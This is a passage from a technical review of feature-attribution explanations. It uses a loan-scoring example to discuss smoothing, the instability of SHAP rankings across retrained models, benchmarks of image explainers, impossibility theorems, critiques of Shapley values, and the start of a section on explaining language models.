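Smoothing can harm an explanation, as it does for the loan rule with a sharp threshold at 80 per cent utilisation. The Shapley values for history and utilisation are both 2 for the applicant, whose utilisation is 80.5 per cent, and both zero for her neighbour, whose utilisation is 79.5 per cent. Suppose the lender smooths these values by averaging them over copies of each person whose utilisation varies evenly by up to five percentage points either way. The rule then applies to 55 per cent of the applicant's copies and 45 per cent of the neighbour's, so both values become 1.1 for the applicant and 0.9 for the neighbour.

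The two explanations are now 0.28 apart, down from 2.83. But the neighbour's explanation gives her utilisation as a reason for her score, even though resetting it would not change the score. Additivity also fails, because each list's sum is 1.8 away from the true score difference.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure this kind of cost for image networks. They treat a smoothed gradient as the exact gradient of a different, smoother model F̃, and define the "explanation gap" as

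G = ∫ ‖∇F(x) − ∇F̃(x)‖² dx

taken over the training data. The smoother model usually exists only in theory, so they estimate the gap from the heatmaps. They compute each heatmap's expected frequency, which is higher for grainier images, and take the difference from the plain gradient's. On a small convolutional network, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 in the paper's units, a gap of 0.104. The gap was 0.017 on a larger convolutional network and 0.001 on a vision transformer.

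These figures are weak evidence that smoothing makes explanations less faithful. The gap measures how far a method departs from the plain gradient, so the gradient itself has a gap of zero by definition. Any departure counts as a loss, although it is one only for a reader who wants to know about tiny changes to the input. On the loan model with the ripple, the swinging gradient would get a perfect result and the steady 4 would not. The estimate also compares only graininess, so two heatmaps that highlight different objects could have no gap between them.

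Changing the model can avoid the conflict. Most image networks use ReLU units, whose output has a sharp corner at zero. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the small network with rounded corners, the plain gradient's expected frequency was 0.202, with no smoothing and therefore no gap. Yeh and colleagues got a similar result when they compared an ordinary digit network with one trained on deliberately altered images. The gradient's sensitivity fell from 2.32 on the ordinary network to 0.21 on the other, and its infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. Developers can use these techniques before they release a model, but the techniques cannot help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

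Adjusting the amount of noise in SmoothGrad is also an unreliable way to control the balance between fidelity and stability. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, credit Tan and Tian (2023) with showing that this balance is sensitive to the amount of noise. Tadesse and colleagues then tested SmoothGrad on simple functions and found that more noise did not always increase stability. It lowered fidelity and left stability unchanged for a sum of cubes, and could make both worse for a sum of exponentials.

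Both results follow from simple algebra. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over normal noise with standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ². This moves every explanation away from the true gradient by the same amount, so the differences between explanations stay the same. For eˣ, averaging multiplies every gradient by e^(σ²/2), which increases both the errors and the differences.

Tadesse and colleagues, like Mehrpanah and colleagues, define fidelity as closeness to the gradient. Yeh and colleagues instead tested how well explanations predict the effects of much larger changes to the input, such as blanking out part of an image, so their gains are compatible with the losses in the other experiments. In an ablation in the LATEC benchmark, smoothing did not substantially improve fidelity or stability. Developers should therefore test smoothing on their own models before using it, with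 changes of the size their readers care about, rather than apply it by default.

### Setting the balance explicitly

Tadesse and colleagues propose choosing the balance openly instead of adjusting the noise and hoping for the best. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), finds the attributions that minimise a weighted sum of losses. With only fidelity and input stability in the mix, the sum is

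λ_F · Σₙ ‖φₙ − ∇F(xₙ)‖² + λ_S · Σₙ,ₘ sₙₘ · ‖φₙ − φₘ‖²

where φₙ is the explanation of input xₙ, sₙₘ is the similarity between two inputs, and the user sets the weights λ_F and λ_S. Users can add terms for simplicity or for how evenly attributions vary across an image.

Suppose two similar applicants have gradients of 4 and 0 for one feature, and we count their difference once, with a similarity of 1. With equal weights on fidelity and stability, POE gives them 2.67 and 1.33. If stability has ten times the weight of fidelity, they get 2.10 and 1.90. As the weight on stability grows, both values approach 2, which is again the constant explanation.

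If all the inputs are known in advance, the calculation is a standard optimisation problem. For inputs that arrive one at a time, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, which estimates a whole function from a limited number of points. POE can be slow, but on most of their test functions it was the only method that covered the full range of optimal balances between fidelity and stability. This is unsurprising, because POE minimises the same losses that the test measures.

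POE's main advantage is that a reader who knows the weights can see that the developer gave up some fidelity for stability. The developer still needs a basis for choosing the weights, and Tadesse and colleagues cite a user study in which faithful explanations helped people audit models, while stable ones helped them reason about what would happen in other cases. Because the fidelity term rewards closeness to the gradient, an explanation would miss the loan model's sharp threshold even with a weight of 100 per cent on fidelity.

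### Models that rank two features in opposite orders

Retraining leads to a conflict that smoothing cannot remove. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when retrained models disagree about which of two features matters more, no ranking of the features can have all three of these properties:

- it follows each model, placing one feature above another whenever the model attributes more to it;
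- it is the same for every model;
- it orders every pair of features.

To prove this, suppose feature j has a larger attribution than feature k in model A, but a smaller one in model B. A ranking that orders every pair of features and is the same for every model must put either j or k first. If it puts j first, it contradicts the attributions in model B, and if it puts k first, it contradicts those in model A.

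For example, one of the lender's two models uses the delinquency column and the other uses its duplicate, missed payments, so any ranking that puts the same column first for both models is wrong about one of them.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so its conclusion follows from its premises. It is unclear how often those premises hold and whether anyone needs a ranking with all three properties.

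The proof does not require correlated features or equally good models, but these conditions explain why conflicting models arise. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, swapping their roles in a good model produces an equally good model with the attributions reversed. But real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, and correlation alone is not enough to produce conflicting models. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, age had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of the credit history, but no correlated pair changed order between models. Age contributed about three times as much as credit history, so random differences between training runs did not reverse their order.

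It is unclear how much the true effects of two correlated features must differ to avoid reversals in their order. Caraker and colleagues ran two simulations in which the features had a correlation of 0.9 and their true effects differed by 0.2. The order reversed 48 per cent of the time in one simulation and never in the other.

The reversals also require some source of variation between the models. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a popular program for training tree ensembles, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. The reversals returned when they trained the models on different random subsets of the data.

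A ranking can exaggerate tiny differences. If one model gives 2.01 and 2.00 to two features and the next gives 2.00 and 2.01, the ranking changes but the attributions hardly do. In the clearest real example, however, many of the reversals were substantial. The variables "worst perimeter" and "worst area" in the breast-tumour data have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed about half the time. Their average attributions were 0.940 and 0.901, but the ratio that Caraker and colleagues report implies that the gap between the two attributions had a standard deviation of about 0.26 from model to model.

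### The size of the effect in boosted trees

Caraker and colleagues also derive a formula for how unequally a model treats two correlated features. It applies to boosted trees, which a program trains in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose two features have correlation ρ and the first tree splits on one of them. That split uses up the information the two share, which leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance. If later trees choose between the features in proportion to what they still offer, the numbers of splits over T trees are

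T / (2 − ρ²) and (1 − ρ²) · T / (2 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9 and 100 trees, these come to 84 and 16. If attributions are proportional to the number of splits, their ratio is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

which is about 5.3. In the next training run, the other feature may be chosen first and get the larger share.

The derivation assumes that each tree extracts all the information in its feature and that the trees' choices are nearly independent, but real trees do not behave this way. The table compares the formula with the split-count ratios that Caraker and colleagues measured.

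| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

A correction to the formula works well for trees with one split. Splitting a normally distributed feature at its median captures only 2/π, or 64 per cent, of its variance. Replacing ρ² with 0.64·ρ² gives a ratio of 2.06 at ρ = 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. Deeper trees do not follow even the corrected formula. At depth 10, the ratio is already above 2 when the correlation is weak, so something other than correlation causes most of the inequality. Attributions are also not closely proportional to split counts. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and Lean can confirm its algebra but not its assumptions about trees.

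The general proof does not depend on the formula, and other kinds of model behave differently. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one feature of a correlated pair and drop the other, which makes the ratio infinite. In a random forest, the trees train independently, so the two features' shares become more equal as trees are added.

### How common the reversals are

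Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets and computed the average absolute SHAP value of every feature. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. In 52 data sets, or 68 per cent, the order of at least one such pair by this value was reversed in more than 10 per cent of the models. The share was 35 per cent for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest.

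A single pair is enough for a data set to count as unstable, even if neither feature matters much to the predictions. The 68 per cent therefore does not mean that 68 per cent of explanations would change, or that the most important feature would change. On the tumour data, 37 per cent of all pairs were unstable, but each training run also used a different set of test cases. With the test cases fixed, the share fell to 23 per cent.

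Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair whose true reversal rate is 10 per cent. But sampling error can also inflate the figure, since they calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a data set had 20 such independent pairs, it would count as unstable 79 per cent of the time. The survey shows that reversals are common in data sets with many correlated features, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the definition.

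Training with different seeds causes far more reversals than sampling noise in SHAP does. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one small neural network for the tumour data, with a new set of reference records each time, and found that 11 per cent of pairs were unstable. Across 20 networks trained with different seeds, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable.

### Averaging and reporting ties

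Caraker and colleagues propose dropping the requirement to rank every pair of features. Their method, DASH, leaves the deployed model unchanged. It trains M models with different seeds, averages each feature's attribution over them, and reports a tie when the models do not clearly favour either feature. To check for a tie, a user can divide the average difference between two features' attributions by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the difference across models divided by √M. A result below 1.96 counts as a tie.

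They recommend at least 25 models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent. Some pairs need many more. If Δ is the average difference between two features and σ is its standard deviation across models, keeping reversals to 5 per cent takes about

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

models. For the perimeter and area of the tumours, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. Averages over 25 models still reversed this pair 29.8 per cent of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was just one full set to average.

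The rule for ties leaves some instability, because a pair with a test statistic near 1.96 can be tied in one set of models and ordered in the next. A tie also does not prove that the two features are equally important. With enough models, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

Removing the cause before training may be simpler. The lender could delete one of her two duplicate columns without losing any information. If two columns are only similar, deleting one may discard useful information and change the predictions.

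### Which model the explanation is about

The main objection to calling this an impossibility is that a changed ranking can accurately reflect a changed model, as it does with the lender's duplicate columns. On this view, the problem lies in the training process, which produces models that work differently, and the explanation method only reveals the difference. Caraker and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they state that SHAP computes the right values for each model.

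They reply that people often want to know about more than one model. A medical researcher who explains a tumour model usually wants to learn which measurements carry information about cancer. An answer that changes with the random seed is partly an accident of training, and another laboratory will not be able to reproduce it. A regulator who examines how a lender builds its models has a similar interest. For both, a ranking averaged over many models, with ties allowed, is better than a ranking from one model.

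The refused applicant's notice, by contrast, has to give the factors behind her own refusal, and only one model scored her. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2 per cent would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. They argue that a notice based on DASH would be stable, honest and compliant with the law. But if the model that scored her used delinquency alone, a notice based on an average could also name missed payments, which played no part in the decision.

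The same distinction limits their claim that checking a model for discrimination with SHAP is a "coin flip" when features are correlated. Their concern is with features such as a postcode, which can stand in for race. Chance may well determine which of several similar models training produces, but whether the deployed model responds to the postcode is a fixed fact that an auditor can check by changing the postcode and querying the model. The claim therefore applies only to an audit meant to cover every model the lender might have trained.

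If delinquency and missed payments were exact duplicates, conditional SHAP would divide the credit equally between them in both of the lender's models. It would be stable, but only because it describes the data as well as the model. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem for features with equal effects. Small differences between near-duplicates could indeed still reverse their order. However, their experiments used the interventional mode of the shap package, which they acknowledge is not a full test of conditional SHAP.

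Other researchers have studied sets of equally good models without framing the problem as an impossibility. As Caraker and colleagues summarise this work, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) showed that models with the same test performance can behave differently after deployment. Herren and Hahn (2023) developed statistical methods for ranking features across such models. Laberge and colleagues (2023) looked for consensus among them and concluded that rankings are inherently partial, meaning that some pairs of features have no order.

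Consensus and averaging can give different answers. Suppose 70 per cent of the lender's training runs produce a model that uses delinquency and the rest produce one that uses missed payments. The average attributions are 2.1 for delinquency and 0.9 for missed payments, so with enough models DASH would rank delinquency first, which is wrong for 30 per cent of the models. A rule that keeps only the orderings on which every model agrees would leave the two columns unordered. This rule gives fewer orderings, but each one holds for whichever model the lender deploys. However, one unusual model can remove an ordering that all the others share, so the result depends on which models count as good enough to include.

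For a single decision, the lender can treat fidelity and stability separately. Caraker and colleagues suggest a similar approach for engineers debugging a deployed model, who would report that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the DASH average. The lender could likewise take the reasons in the applicant's notice from the model that refused her, and record how often retrained models gave the same reasons. If some of those models would have approved her, no explanation method can fix that disagreement.

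## What speed and generality cost in fidelity

A lender that wants reasons on the screen while an applicant waits cannot spend a minute computing them. It might expect faster methods to have lower fidelity, and methods that work on any model to have lower fidelity too. Experiments on image networks only partly support the expectation about speed. The expectation about generality has led to several impossibility proofs, which are correct but apply less widely than they seem to.

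### Nine methods on one graphics card

Møller and colleagues ran nine methods on four image classifiers, using one type of graphics card. Three are convolutional networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt and VGG16) and one is a vision transformer (ViT). Fidelity is again the insertion area minus the deletion area, averaged over 1,000 images. Sensitivity, measured on 100 images, is the average change in an explanation when a little noise is added to the image, so lower is better.

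| Method | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM (learned explainer) | 0.494 | 0.152 | 0.004 |
| Plain gradient ("saliency") | 0.294 | 1.332 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.599 | 0.013 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 1.350 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 | 0.092 |
| IBA | 0.455 | 0.189 | 0.240 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.386 | 0.730 | 4.7 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 | 12.8 |

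Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and Grad-SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients. IBA (information bottleneck attribution) runs a separate search on each image for the parts it can mask with noise without losing the prediction. Smooth Pixel Mask searches for a small region that preserves the prediction. The ninth method, NEMt, is an earlier learned explainer that has a fidelity of 0.423 and takes 0.005 seconds.

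The paper describes the times as averages "for the full evaluation dataset", but they must be times per image, because otherwise Ra-NEM would take four millionths of a second per image, too short for even one pass through a network.

Ra-NEM leads in all three columns. Without the learned explainers, only three methods are worth considering on these averages. The plain gradient is the fastest, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.096 higher in fidelity but takes 5 milliseconds longer, and IBA scores a further 0.065 higher but takes a fraction of a second. The other four are worse choices because Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-SHAP, integrated gradients and Smooth Pixel Mask on every measure, and IBA beats RISE and runs about 50 times as fast.

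### Why the averages mislead

IBA's scores cover only the three convolutional networks, because Møller and colleagues found no version of it for vision transformers. On those three, RISE has a fidelity of 0.451, almost level with IBA's 0.455. IBA's published average time is too low because it is the total for three networks divided by four. The correct average is 0.320 seconds. IBA is still about 40 times as fast as RISE on the same networks, but it is no longer clearly more faithful.

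The fidelity scores for each network differ much more than the averages suggest:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not run |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
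| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |

On the convolutional networks, choosing a fast method sacrifices little fidelity. Grad-CAM++ takes about 12 milliseconds, and its average fidelity of 0.436 is within 0.02 of IBA's. On the transformer, Grad-CAM++ is the worst of the eight methods tested, and the plain gradient beats it on fidelity, sensitivity and time. Integrated gradients is the most faithful method on the transformer apart from Ra-NEM, but a developer who relied on the overall averages would rule it out and choose the wrong method for that model.

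RISE makes thousands of extra queries, taking 11 seconds per image on the transformer and 14 on ConvNeXt, yet it ranks only sixth of eight and seventh of nine for fidelity, respectively. Møller and colleagues suspect that its smooth, rounded heatmaps suit older convolutional networks but not models that process an image in patches. They did not test this, which they could have done by giving RISE finer masks.

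Ra-NEM's lead also needs qualifying, because its training optimises the same kind of curve used to calculate the fidelity scores. A result in the appendix partly addresses this concern. A version trained using only random noise to replace pixels scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, against 0.468 for the full version, although the test replaces pixels with blur and zeros. Ra-NEM therefore does not depend on having seen the test's replacements during training. However, the training and test images came from the same collection, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

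Two published margins are also too large. The text reports that Ra-NEM leads NEMt by 0.095 on ConvNeXt, but their scores differ by 0.028. Another table compares Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 on ResNet50 with the scores of gradient methods improved by a noise filter. The unfiltered scores in that table match the averages over all four networks, so the best filtered score, 0.407, should probably be compared with Ra-NEM's average of 0.494.

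#### Training time

The main results omit the explainer's training time. According to the appendix, Ra-NEM needs 700 seconds for ResNet50, 869 for ConvNeXt, 913 for the transformer and 980 for VGG16. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM's faster explanations make up for the training time after 76 images compared with RISE, about 6,100 compared with IBA and more than 100,000 compared with Grad-CAM++.

Ra-NEM still has a trade-off between speed and fidelity, but it arises during training. Each training step can use several different numbers of visible pixels per image, and using more of them slows training but raises fidelity. For ResNet50, training with one number per image takes 252 seconds and gives a fidelity of 0.520, below both RISE and IBA, while training with eight takes 967 seconds and gives 0.617. The published fidelity of 0.607 was obtained with six. Five repeat runs at that setting scored slightly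 lower, between 0.581 and 0.602, but all were above RISE's 0.568.

Ra-NEM is also less general than RISE. Training it requires gradients from the explained network, and the explainer uses that network's internal values. A bank that can only query its supplier's model could run RISE but not Ra-NEM, so it would have to accept the 13 seconds RISE takes.

### Attributions that cannot tell rising from falling

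SHAP and integrated gradients are popular in large part because they have guarantees that hold for almost any model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these guarantees prevent people from using the attributions to answer some ordinary questions.

One guarantee is additivity, using the average score over many reference inputs instead of a single reference score. The other is linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, F(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), feature j receives the attribution the method would give it for fⱼ alone.

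Now suppose that a user wants to know how the score responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. She has two possibilities in mind, such as "rising" and "falling", and has to decide between them from the attributions alone. Let p₀ be her lowest chance of being right among all the models that rise, and p₁ her lowest chance among those that fall. For any method with both guarantees, and any way of reading its attributions,

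p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case she cannot do better than guess.

The theorem requires some of the reference inputs to lie outside the range of δ around the current value. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

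#### Three models of credit utilisation

A score that depends only on credit utilisation is enough to show the problem. The applicant's utilisation is 0.80 and the reference applicant's is 0.20. Three models give these scores:

| Model | At 0.20 (reference) | At 0.75 | At 0.80 (applicant) | At 0.85 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.75 | 4 | 4.25 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 3 |
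| C | 4 | 3.75 | 4 | 4.25 | 0 |

With one feature, additivity requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the reference score. This gives 3 for both models A and B, but paying off a little debt improves the score under A and worsens it under B. Model C behaves exactly like A near the applicant, yet its attribution is zero. Raising a feature with a positive attribution can therefore lower the score, and a feature with zero attribution can still affect it. The plain gradient correctly describes these local effects, with values of 5, −5 and 5 for A, B and C if the scores follow straight lines near the applicant.

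The proof generalises this construction. We keep the model's behaviour near the applicant the same and tilt the model at points further away until the average reference score produces the desired attribution. Linearity extends the argument to more features, because the other features' contributions can be set to zero. A rising and a falling model can thus have identical attributions. If the user answers "rising" with probability q when she sees those attributions, p₀ is at most q and p₁ is at most 1 − q.

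#### Whether real models behave like this

A worst case among all possible networks need not resemble anything that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages. For the simple models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, under certain conditions on the reference data. (Their proof needs reference values that average zero, a condition missing from the statement.)

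They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images, and explained 20 inputs per network. One task was to say whether raising a feature would raise the output on average, for changes of up to 10 per cent of the feature's range. The other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

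The results for tabular data are a serious concern because people use attributions for such tasks. The results for images matter less because each feature was a single pixel, and few users need to know what happens when one pixel gets brighter.

#### Questions outside the theorem

The theorem does not cover linear models, for which the usual methods correctly recover each feature's effect. It also does not cover methods that lack one or both guarantees, including occlusion, LIME and the plain gradient, though these can fail for other reasons. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for marginal SHAP and expect a similar result for conditional SHAP. They assume continuous features but think the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

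Most importantly, the theorem concerns behaviour near the input, not the comparison with the reference. In the utilisation example, 3 is exactly how much higher her score is than it would be at the reference value. A refusal notice that compares an applicant with an approved one makes this kind of comparison, but it misleads her if she reads it as advice about small changes.

For such changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Running it at 0.75 and 0.85 is enough to tell A from B, but the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features checked together. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. This assumes a known limit on how fast the score can change.

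### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider what an explanation adds to what the reader already knows. Before seeing the explanation, the reader knows the prediction and has some idea of what the model could be. The explanation is informative if it narrows the set of possible models in a way that matters for other predictions.

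To make this exact, let 𝓕 be the set of models she considers possible. 𝓕_predict contains those that make the observed prediction at her input, and 𝓕_explain those that would also produce the observed explanation. Günther and colleagues measure the size of a set by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its members can fit random labels:

Rₙ(𝓕) = E[ sup_{f∈𝓕} (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and "sup" picks out the best fit in the set. An explanation is informative if Rₙ(𝓕_explain) is strictly smaller than Rₙ(𝓕_predict).

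An "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction has perfect fidelity by many definitions, but it rules out nothing and so is uninformative. The same can be true of familiar methods if the model may be complex enough:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
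| Marginal SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule that holds for most matching cases | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Some input with a different prediction | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

The loan model with a ripple illustrates the result for gradients, because the slope at one point can't be used to predict the score a short distance away. Although SHAP averages over much of the data, its values depend only on the model's overall average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such inputs, so a deep enough tree can fit any labels on the sample and still produce the required SHAP values.

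Explanations can be informative even for complex models. A rule without exceptions, such as "everyone with utilisation above 90 per cent is refused", is informative for trees of any depth because it describes a whole region of inputs. The nearest input with a different prediction also describes a region, because every closer input must have the same prediction as the original, but the usual search programs do not guarantee finding the nearest one. For functions of limited slope, a gradient becomes informative if the developer guarantees that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance. A certificate of input stability can therefore supply information that the gradient lacks.

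The definition overlooks inputs that matter to the refused applicant. She wants to know what her score would be with lower utilisation and everything else unchanged. Those hypothetical applicants share three of her four feature values, so a random sample misses them. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative by this definition even for sums of single-feature trees, where a feature's SHAP value equals its actual contribution minus its average contribution. That number is useful to her, although she can't use it to learn anything about an unrelated applicant.

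Günther and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that a local explanation need only concern one decision, but reply that explanation methods probe the model at other inputs, so an explanation should also provide some information about those inputs. This is reasonable for an auditor, who wants to generalise from a few explained decisions to the rest. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods suit audits or high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or the explanation stable. Their definition of "informative" does not measure how much information an explanation carries, so an explanation that meets it could still be nearly useless.

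### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Another objection concerns what Shapley values measure, and it applies even with unlimited computing time. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use abductive explanations to decide which features are relevant. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, when no smaller subset of them does. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

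One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. The model outputs the value of feature 2 when feature 1 is on and the value of feature 3 when it is off. When feature 1 is on and feature 2 is off, those two features determine the output and feature 3 is irrelevant. If feature 3 is also on, and all eight combinations are equally likely as references, the Shapley values for features 1, 2 and 3 are −0.25, −0.375 and 0.125. The irrelevant feature gets credit, though its value is smaller in magnitude than the others.

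The order can also reverse. Suppose a lender gives a risk score of 1 to anyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, people with a steady job score 0 and people without a steady job score 4. If an applicant has both a guarantor and a steady job, the guarantor alone fixes her score at 1, so her job is irrelevant.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the average score is 1.5. Adding the guarantor first lowers the average by 0.5, to 1. Adding the job first lowers it to 0.5, and adding the guarantor then raises it by 0.5, to 1. The guarantor's two contributions cancel, so its Shapley value is 0, while the job's is −0.5. Using a single reference person with neither a job nor a guarantor does not help, because it gives values of −1 for the guarantor and −2 for the job.

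*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of variables. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs. It is less clear how often this happens in trained models, because the proofs show only that such models exist.

#### Replies to the criticism

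Defenders can point out that Shapley values use a different notion of irrelevance, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls "uninformativeness". Under this notion, a feature must get zero only if it never changes the model's output. The steady job changes the score of anyone without a guarantor, so its value need not be zero. On this view, the job's −0.5 correctly measures how knowing about it changes the expected score, and the error is to read it as a statement about what guaranteed the prediction.

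A feature's relevance also depends on whether one is explaining the score or the decision. If the lender approves everyone with a score below 3, a steady job alone guarantees approval, so the job is relevant to the decision even though it is irrelevant to the exact score. This distinction doesn't solve the problem with Shapley values in the yes-or-no examples, because the output there is already the decision.

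Another reply is that Shapley values can be defined in other ways. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that the counterexamples use the established definition, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, and that counting only the smallest sufficient sets would not change the conclusion.

The critics later moved towards repairing the method. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's rule for dividing credit but changes what it divides. For example, one could give a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. The guarantor would then get a credit of 1 and the job 0. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) also modify existing SHAP software and report that this removes some of the known problems with negligible effect on performance. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), they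 still call the original method a prime example of a "provable lack of rigor".

The counterexamples are correct, and they show that a Shapley ranking can't be read as a list of what guaranteed a prediction. They don't show that Shapley values misrepresent the quantity their formula defines. Measures that respect relevance can also be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative that requires listing every abductive explanation, which is difficult for complex models. They argue that no measure that respects relevance is likely to be computable in polynomial time, even for a class of logic circuits whose exact Shapley values can be computed quickly.

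### Choosing between a general and a specialised method

Specialising in one kind of model can make an explanation faster and more precise, but it does not necessarily change the question being answered. TreeSHAP, for example, removes the sampling error of KernelSHAP. But a decision tree can reproduce every score in the utilisation table, and an exact Shapley calculation on that tree, with the same reference applicant, would still return 3 for both A and B. A lender with that problem needs a method designed for the question it wants answered.

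For a question about a change near the input, the size of the change should guide the choice of method. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), shows that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, all approximate the model locally. They differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they penalise errors. A gradient suits an engineer studying tiny changes, while an applicant who might clear half her debt needs a method that covers a change of that size, or the model's output when queried directly with the lower balance.

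A minimal sufficient set identifies feature values that together guaranteed the decision, with none that could be left out. The loan model has only four yes-or-no features, so the lender can find such a set by checking sixteen combinations. For a large network, the lender may have to accept a rule with a measured rate of exceptions, which an auditor should not treat as a guarantee.

A learned explainer like Ra-NEM is a sensible candidate for producing many heatmaps if the developer has full access to the network and can test the explainer on it. Someone with a few hundred images and a convolutional network could start with Grad-CAM++, but should compare it with integrated gradients before using it on a transformer.

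## Explaining large language models

The loan model takes four numbers and returns one, whereas a large language model that answers a question about an applicant's file may take thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns text. People explain that text by scoring parts of the prompt, tracing the model's internal calculation, or reading the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The obstacles depend on the approach and on whether the person explaining the text has the model's weights or can only send it queries.

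### Scoring parts of the prompt

Removal methods need a score, but a written answer has none. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the average log-probability that the model gives to its original answer when parts of the prompt are masked, so one explanation covers the whole answer. Methods that explain each generated token have to repeat the computation at every step (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*).

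Joint effects matter more in language than in the loan model. For example, a classifier might give the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" a score of +2 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −2 if only one is present. Whichever of the two words is added first lowers the score by 4, and the other raises it by 4, so each word's effects average to a Shapley value of zero. The attributions would miss the phrase that decides the score. Testing every combination is impractical, because 1,000 words form about 8 trillion groups of five.

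SPEX writes the score as a sum with one term for each group of features:

f(M) = Σ_T (−1)^|T ∩ M| · F(T)

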